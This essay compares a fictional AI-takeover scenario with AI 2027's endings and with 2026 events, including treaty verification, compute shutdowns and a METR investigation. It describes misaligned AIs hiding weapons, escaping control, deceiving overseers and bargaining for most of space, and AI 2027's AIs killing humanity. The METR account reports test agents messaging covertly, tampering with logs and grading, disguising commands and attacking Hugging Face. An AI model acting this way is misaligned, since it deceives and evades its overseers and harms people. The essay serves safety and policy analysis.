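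Veld replied that revealing the weapons would hurt the AIs only if they meant to go on building up in secret. If there's no deal, they plan to strike immediately with drones, biological weapons and disinformation meant to provoke a nuclear launch, so Elara-3 would have too little time to disarm them. They would rather Elara-3 didn't know about the weapons, but their chance of winning is so low that they accept the risk of revealing them. This explains well why the AIs would reveal the weapons, but not how they would prove the weapons exist. In the story, Elara-3 already suspects that they do.

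### Why a promise isn't enough

Even if both sides can find a division they prefer to war, they may not trust each other to stick to it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. He gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone.

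Fearon shows that this kind of problem rules out a stable peace only if the advantage of striking first is larger than the combined harm war would do to both sides. If striking first raised the misaligned AIs' chances from 2% to 10%, for example, that gain would probably be small compared with the harm a war would do to the humans.

The change in relative power is a more serious problem for the December deal. Elara-3 is improving faster than Agent-4 and Deep-2, and it could soon be strong enough to ignore any promise it had made. Fearon explains preventive war in this way. The declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect the rising side to attack. In his model, the rising side has a probability *p*<sub>1</sub> of winning a war now and *p*<sub>2</sub> later. The declining side's cost of war is *c*, and δ is how much each period counts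 relative to the one before. Even if the rising side gives up everything today, the declining side attacks when

δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*(1 − δ)<sup>2</sup>.

As another example, if Elara-3's chance of winning rises from 90% to 99% and δ is 0.99, Agent-4 and Deep-2 should attack unless their losses from war would be about eight times the value of owning everything forever. The threshold is so high because a side that cares about the long run gains little from a concession that lasts one period. The real offer is even worse, because Elara-3 can't hand over any of space in December 2027 and everything it offers is decades away.

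*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, uses Fearon's argument to claim that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant as one state approaches superintelligence. Veld's AIs avoid such a war because they find ways to make their promises believable. Fearon points out that a rising state can sometimes prevent an attack by limiting the source of its new strength. In the scenario, America's new strength comes from compute, and the treaty begins by turning most of that compute off.

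### Turning off the compute

At first the treaty relies on measures that inspectors can check by looking. Governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the high-speed cables between the chips that stay on. Chips in a large training run must keep exchanging updates to the model, whereas chips serving customers need to send only text. For a model with a trillion weights, an update at one byte per weight is a terabyte, which takes about 28 hours to send over a link limited to 10 megabytes a second. Training needs many such updates, so cutting the cables would slow it a great deal. Veld's claim that this makes training impossible is too strong, because methods such as DiLoCo let groups of chips train separately for a while and exchange updates only occasionally.

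The next step is to fit the large computing clusters with "server verifiers", tamper-resistant devices that let auditors confirm that nobody is using the servers for training. Governments can then lift the limits on cables. Finally, factories make new chips that can run only Consensus-1. The AIs expect that making enough of them will take nearly a year.

Intelligence agencies also have to look for undeclared compute and hope that it stays below 5% of the total. With 90% of all compute switched off, a hidden 5% would be about half as much as the compute still running openly. Agent-4's weights are already public, so anyone with hidden chips could run it without training a model.

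The AI Futures Project has since published its own plan for a treaty, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). The plan recommends, rather than predicts, that the US and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. In it, the two countries make their deal in 2029 and publish all AI research.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how each government could check that the other was keeping the deal. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, which is possible because only a few companies can design or make them. They would use sales records to trace existing chips and move them to datacenters that both sides could audit. The team estimates this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

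That estimate gives little reason for confidence in Veld's treaty. The governments in his story may miss a share more than three times as large, and whoever hides it can use AIs that are superhuman researchers. The governments also have much less time to prepare. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology in AI 2040 would take one or two years to get ready. In Veld's story, the US starts funding verification in late October, and the treaty takes effect two months later. Veld says in a note that the measures work only because people had invested in them beforehand, and that writing the scenario made such research seem more important to him.

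*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that crude measures, such as inspectors visiting datacenters, counting chips and installing cameras, could begin immediately. More precise tools are at an early stage. The working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (June 2026) was still proposing what researchers should build to retrofit existing datacenters. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips. The pilot copies the rack's network traffic so that a separate machine can repeat some of the work and check the results. In Veld's scenario, governments have to install verifiers in every large cluster within months.

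They also need the chip factories to survive. A reader on the AI Futures Project blog thought Veld had neglected the fight over chips, and that some countries would destroy the factories. Veld expects countries to prefer cyberattacks, because bombing a factory would cause a much greater backlash. He considered writing a separate scenario about an attack on Taiwan, where TSMC makes a large share of the most advanced chips.

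He estimates that sabotage would slow AI progress by about 10%, which would make little difference to the bargain. The US regains its lead about a month after learning that it has fallen behind, so the slowdown would add roughly three days. But if sabotage halved the pace, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have another month to build up weapons. An attack on Taiwan could also delay the chips for Consensus-1, leaving the world dependent on the most painful measures for longer.

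### Consensus-1 as the sheriff

Verification can reveal that someone has broken an agreement, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to keep it. Friedman makes this criticism of the AI Futures Project's plan in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that monitoring gives neither country a reason to keep accepting the deal as technology, leaders and relative power change. Astral Codex Ten treats the collapse of the deal as the biggest danger of going too slowly. The START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. AI 2040 therefore aims to finish its work within a decade or two. Veld's secret bargain has to last longer, because Agent-4 and Deep-2 don't receive their share until humans and AIs go to space.

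Consensus-1 is supposed to solve this by acting as the enforcer that Fearon's gunslingers lack. Veld compares it to a government that people obey so that their neighbours can't rob them. Once it runs on most of the world's AI chips, and the new chips can't run anything else, no single party can easily build a rival. The deal then no longer depends on whether the US or Deep-2 still likes the terms.

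All three AIs therefore have to trust Consensus-1 more than they trust each other. Veld says they do because they designed it. But each would benefit from secretly building in a preference for its own side, so they would need to be able to detect one another's tampering. The October tests are some evidence that they could, since Elara-3 correctly concluded that Agent-4 was misaligned even though the human scientists couldn't tell. Still, the AIs are only "fairly certain" that Consensus-1 has the goals they intended.

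Most governments can't check Consensus-1. The reader who asked about the weapons also asked why other countries wouldn't be suspicious, particularly when the US seemed to be giving up its lead for nothing. Veld agreed that they would be, and noted that the plan for Consensus-1 is public except for the clause about space. He thinks they would still sign because the alternatives are war or a superintelligence under American control, and because all the AIs are urging them to. The first reason is stronger. The AIs' agreement ought to make governments more suspicious of a private deal between them, since two of them had accused each other of misalignment only two months earlier.

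The division of space could also undermine the deal that created it. Fearon observes that countries often bargain over sources of power, such as strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands, partly because it feared he would use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. The AIs' deal concedes much more, since Agent-4 and Deep-2 would get three-quarters of the universe. They would eventually have three times the resources of the humans and Elara-3, and Consensus-1 would have to remain strong enough to restrain them. Veld doesn't say whether the chips they build on other planets would also have to run Consensus-1.

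## How does it differ from AI 2027's endings, and what do the events of 2026 show?

In AI 2027, the committee that decides Agent-4's fate votes 6–4 to carry on in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending. The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible. It then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point, which became the slowdown ending.

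### AI 2027's two endings

In the race ending, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By December 2027 Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, the Cabinet and the military, who find it the best employee they have ever had. China's leader, afraid of both an American victory and a misaligned AI, offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the President refuses because the US is winning.

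In 2028 Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, secretly agree to support each other against the humans. Each tells its own military that the other side is building terrible weapons, and gets robot factories as a result. The two countries make peace in 2029 and replace both AIs with Consensus-1, which the AIs designed together. Its official goal is for both countries to flourish, but it actually pursues a compromise between the two AIs' own goals. In mid-2030, when humans get in the way of its expansion, it kills them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

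In the AI Futures Project's slowdown ending, OpenBrain locks the memory bank that Agent-4's copies share and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its earlier research. The versions can't coordinate their answers, so their lies contradict each other. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read a neural network's internals, and had hidden this so that it could make its successor loyal to Agent-4.

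OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to models that reason in readable English. The first of these, Safer-1, speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It's still misaligned, but people can read its reasoning, and experiments on it lead to an aligned successor in January 2028. By April OpenBrain has an aligned superintelligence, Safer-4. In July DeepCent-2, which is misaligned, secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. Safer-4 gets most of space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest, with a few percent extra for letting the US overthrow the Chinese government. They too build a Consensus-1, to enforce both this deal and a public peace treaty.

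Humans prosper in this ending, but power lies with the committee, by then made up of 10 to 20 technology executives and officials, including the President. The full text leaves open whether they ever give up that power. The AI Futures Project's summary more bluntly calls the outcome a "Committee takeover", though one with largely good results.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Veld's ending |
|---|---|---|---|
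| Agent-4 | Builds a successor loyal to itself | OpenBrain shuts it down | Escapes and gets a quarter of space |
| US–China deal | 2029 | July 2028 | December 2027 |
| Designers of Consensus-1 | Two misaligned AIs | One aligned and one misaligned AI | One mostly aligned and two misaligned AIs |
| Who holds power | Consensus-1 | The committee, at least at first | The US on Earth, misaligned AIs in most of space |
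| Humans | All die in 2030 | Prosper and settle space | Prosper, but lose three-quarters of space |

### How close Veld came to the slowdown ending

Veld told the AI Futures Project's readers he was surprised that his scenario ended so much like the slowdown ending when its middle was so different. He had first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it protected the interests of many nations, and ran into problems with both. He doesn't know whether the resemblance reflects "some genuinely interesting feature of reality" or his own lack of imagination. Since he took Consensus-1 from AI 2027 and worked with the people who invented it, the resemblance is weak evidence that real events would go the same way.

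The peace terms are also very different. The US is the stronger side in both stories, but it gets most of space in one and a quarter in the other. In the slowdown ending, the two countries replace their old chips with new ones at the same pace while the economy booms. Veld's treaty comes seven months earlier, before the new chips exist, so governments must switch off most of their compute.

Kokotajlo likes the scenario overall, despite his reservations about its pace and optimism. He says he hadn't carefully considered how two misaligned AIs might cooperate if China stole one and gave it to the other.

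### Can close rivals slow down?

In AI 2027, OpenBrain is afraid to slow down mainly because of China. In Veld's story, its American rivals are close enough to frighten it too, and none of the companies slows down voluntarily.

The real race at the end of 2026 looks more like Veld's. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and none of them dominates as OpenBrain does in AI 2027. Yet two of them have paused or delayed training. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and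 alignment.

Six weeks is longer than OpenBrain's lead at the start of Veld's story. But Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* the AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Rivalry hasn't stopped companies from pausing, but these pauses are weak evidence that they would accept one that set them back substantially.

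Amodei's proposals suggest how much competition matters. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is willing to wait much longer if its rivals have to do the same.

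### Do real AIs resist control?

Agent-4 loses in the slowdown ending because its copies can't communicate privately. Once OpenBrain locks the memory bank, half a million of them have to message each other in English, which weaker AIs can read and check for lies. In Veld's scenario, OpenBrain also locks the memory bank, but by then Agent-4 is already running in China.

In July 2026, OpenAI failed to keep its agents isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the company launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data proving that it had got in. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in a shared store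 of software packages, where they started leaving each other messages by creating folders. About 1,200 agents joined this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so any of them could have submitted the right answer. They didn't, because they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never built that check. Hundreds of agents began replacing the target software, tampering with logs or interfering with the grading. One agent acted as coordinator and gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others ran experiments that might make them fail their own task, to get information for the group. On 11 July about 700 agents were attacking Hugging Face, a platform for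 sharing AI models. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked.

Like Agent-4 in Veld's story, the agents communicated without permission, divided up the work and doctored the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent disguised one command as another, though only on a small scale. This makes the alignment red-teaming look more fragile, since the Department of Energy has to rely on logs from AIs far more capable than these.

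The incident is much weaker evidence about long-term goals. The agents were trying to get a passing score on a test, which doesn't require a plan to survive, gain power or control a successor. Agent-4 plans to do all three. But the incident also doesn't fit the view of the reader on the AI Futures Project blog who attributed real models' failures to mere sloppiness. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. The LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* reports that one agent did refuse, because it judged the plan malicious.

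METR's account has limits. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and left much of the analysis of some 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents that were often unreliable. A later break-in to OpenAI's own systems was outside the scope of their investigation. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and a LessWrong reader criticised the company for imposing such restrictive terms. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

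### Where would Agent-4's goals come from?

METR had already urged AI companies to investigate which motives lie behind serious incidents and how training produces them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The reader who asked about sloppiness wanted to know much the same about Agent-4. He pointed out that an AI can make choices without having goals of its own, as when an image generator asked for a horse chooses the colour of its coat, or when an agent booking a holiday makes many more choices.

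Unlike Veld's scenario, AI 2027 explains why an AI might want information and resources. The AI Futures Project suggests that an AI first learns to gather them because they help it serve its users. Reasoning back to the users' wishes each time takes compute, so training gradually removes that step, and the AI ends up wanting information and resources for their own sake. The collective of Agent-4 copies also wants to survive and grow, for the same reasons companies do, although individual copies don't mind being switched off, which happens all the time.

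The AI Futures Project calls this scenario speculation. The July agents' behavior fits the early part of the story, since they put the score ahead of what the test's designers wanted, and some took risks for the group. But their behavior doesn't show that the rest of the story would follow.

### Can anyone tell which AI is aligned?

The two scenarios differ in how much alignment depends on readable reasoning. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain solves alignment by accepting a much slower AI whose thoughts people can read. In Veld's scenario, Elaris gives up readable text to keep pace with its rivals, and its neuralese model still turns out mostly aligned.

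Veld gave his fullest defence of this optimism on the AI Futures Project blog, in reply to a reader who asked whether alignment has to be all or nothing. He thinks it nearly does for a vastly superhuman AI, because even slightly different goals would give such an AI a reason to disempower anyone who might interfere, much as Stalin had Trotsky killed although their aims were fairly similar. But he thinks less powerful AIs leave some room for error, because developers can notice and correct a model that starts to drift. He borrows Sam Bowman's comparison of these corrections to the bumpers on a bowling lane. The corrections won't work forever, so AIs have to help find a lasting solution before they become too capable.

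Bumpers help only if developers can see the drift. METR's October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* suggests this is already difficult. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

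This makes the ambiguous results of Veld's red-teaming more believable than the neat exposure of Agent-4 in AI 2027. It also makes it less believable that American officials would come to trust Elara-3 within weeks, as they do next in his story. METR could still rely on the limits of Anthropic's models. Nobody could rely on such limits with Elara-3 in November 2027, so the case for trusting it would depend entirely on the kind of evidence that METR found inadequate.

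### Would the public and governments react?

AI 2027 already depicts public anger over AI. After the memo leaks, Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. In the slowdown ending, this pressure helps sway the committee, but Congress approves only a few payments to displaced workers. In Veld's scenario, the public becomes alarmed earlier, after companies release stronger models and the hospital patients die.

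The reader who thought nobody would care cited two polls in which AI ranked as the least important issue. He also cited a survey in which 45% of people thought ChatGPT looked up its answers in a database and only 28% knew that it predicted the next word. He thought that if people did start to care, they would want AI stopped and would take little interest in aligning it. Veld agreed that most people would probably focus on the wrong issues.

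But people have cared about real events even when nobody died. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning of human extinction, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter described a surge of public attention to AI risk. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, calling it a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The reader's other prediction has been more accurate, since much of the pressure is for slower AI development.

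These reactions were slow by the standards of Veld's scenario. California sued four months after the attack, whereas governments in the scenario have negotiated a treaty and are switching off datacenters four months after Agent-4 first appears. Veld expects the executive branch to move fastest, but David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November proposals as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg*.

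### How persuasive are AIs?

The AI Futures Project was careful not to make AI 2027 depend on superhuman persuasion. It says the race ending would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Veld's scenario requires more political skill, because its AIs have to win over dozens of governments within weeks.

Two experiments from 2026 support some of this. In June, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In November, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a slower approach on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Their chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After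 eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

Agent-4's direct appeal to national leaders therefore seems more plausible than the covert campaigns that it and Deep-2 run through chatbots and disguised online accounts. Deep-1's nudging of Chinese experts is harder to judge. The experts rely on Deep-1 to interpret test results they can't check, so it can mislead them about the facts as well as argue with them.

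### Would the US and China make a deal?

In the slowdown ending, American and Chinese diplomats spend December 2027 discussing a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. Their engineers think they could verify an agreement. But neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither is convinced that the technology would stop the other from cheating, so they do nothing. In both of AI 2027's endings, the countries reach a deal only after superintelligent AIs propose one.

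Veld's governments sign before superintelligence arrives, but after Iran's drone strike and the nuclear threats they are also under much more pressure.

Diplomacy between the US and China over AI has started earlier than in AI 2027, where Chinese approaches to the US are still unsuccessful in August 2027. In September 2026 the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, while China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control". These steps fall well short of the "verified slowdown" between the two countries that campaigners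 called for in July, according to Axios's *First look* (2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. Such a rule would matter a lot in Veld's story, where many governments let Agent-4 aim their weapons, but a promise between the United States and China wouldn't bind Iran or Russia.
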